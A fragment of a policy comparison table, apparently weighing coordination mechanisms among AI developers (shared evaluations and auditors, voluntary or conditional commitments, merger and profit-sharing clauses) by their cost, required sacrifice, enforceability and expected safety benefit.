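| Shared evaluations and auditors | About $5 million a year per developer for six evaluators | Low for reports on a safeguard; high if a failed test stops rivals' work | None alone, but they provide the detection that promises and penalties need | Modest, when combined with a penalty or conditional promises |
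| Voluntary and conditional commitments | Very low | Almost none for a pledge made alone; moderate for a mutual promise about a safeguard; high for a slowdown | Little for a simple pledge; all of it if rivals can detect a breach and respond within about a year | Negligible for a simple pledge; modest for an audited conditional one |
| Merger, assist and profit-sharing clauses | High, through weaker incentives and fewer independent checks | Very high | All of it for a full merger or an 85% profit pool; little for an assist clause | Large in principle, but too drastic for a modest cost |
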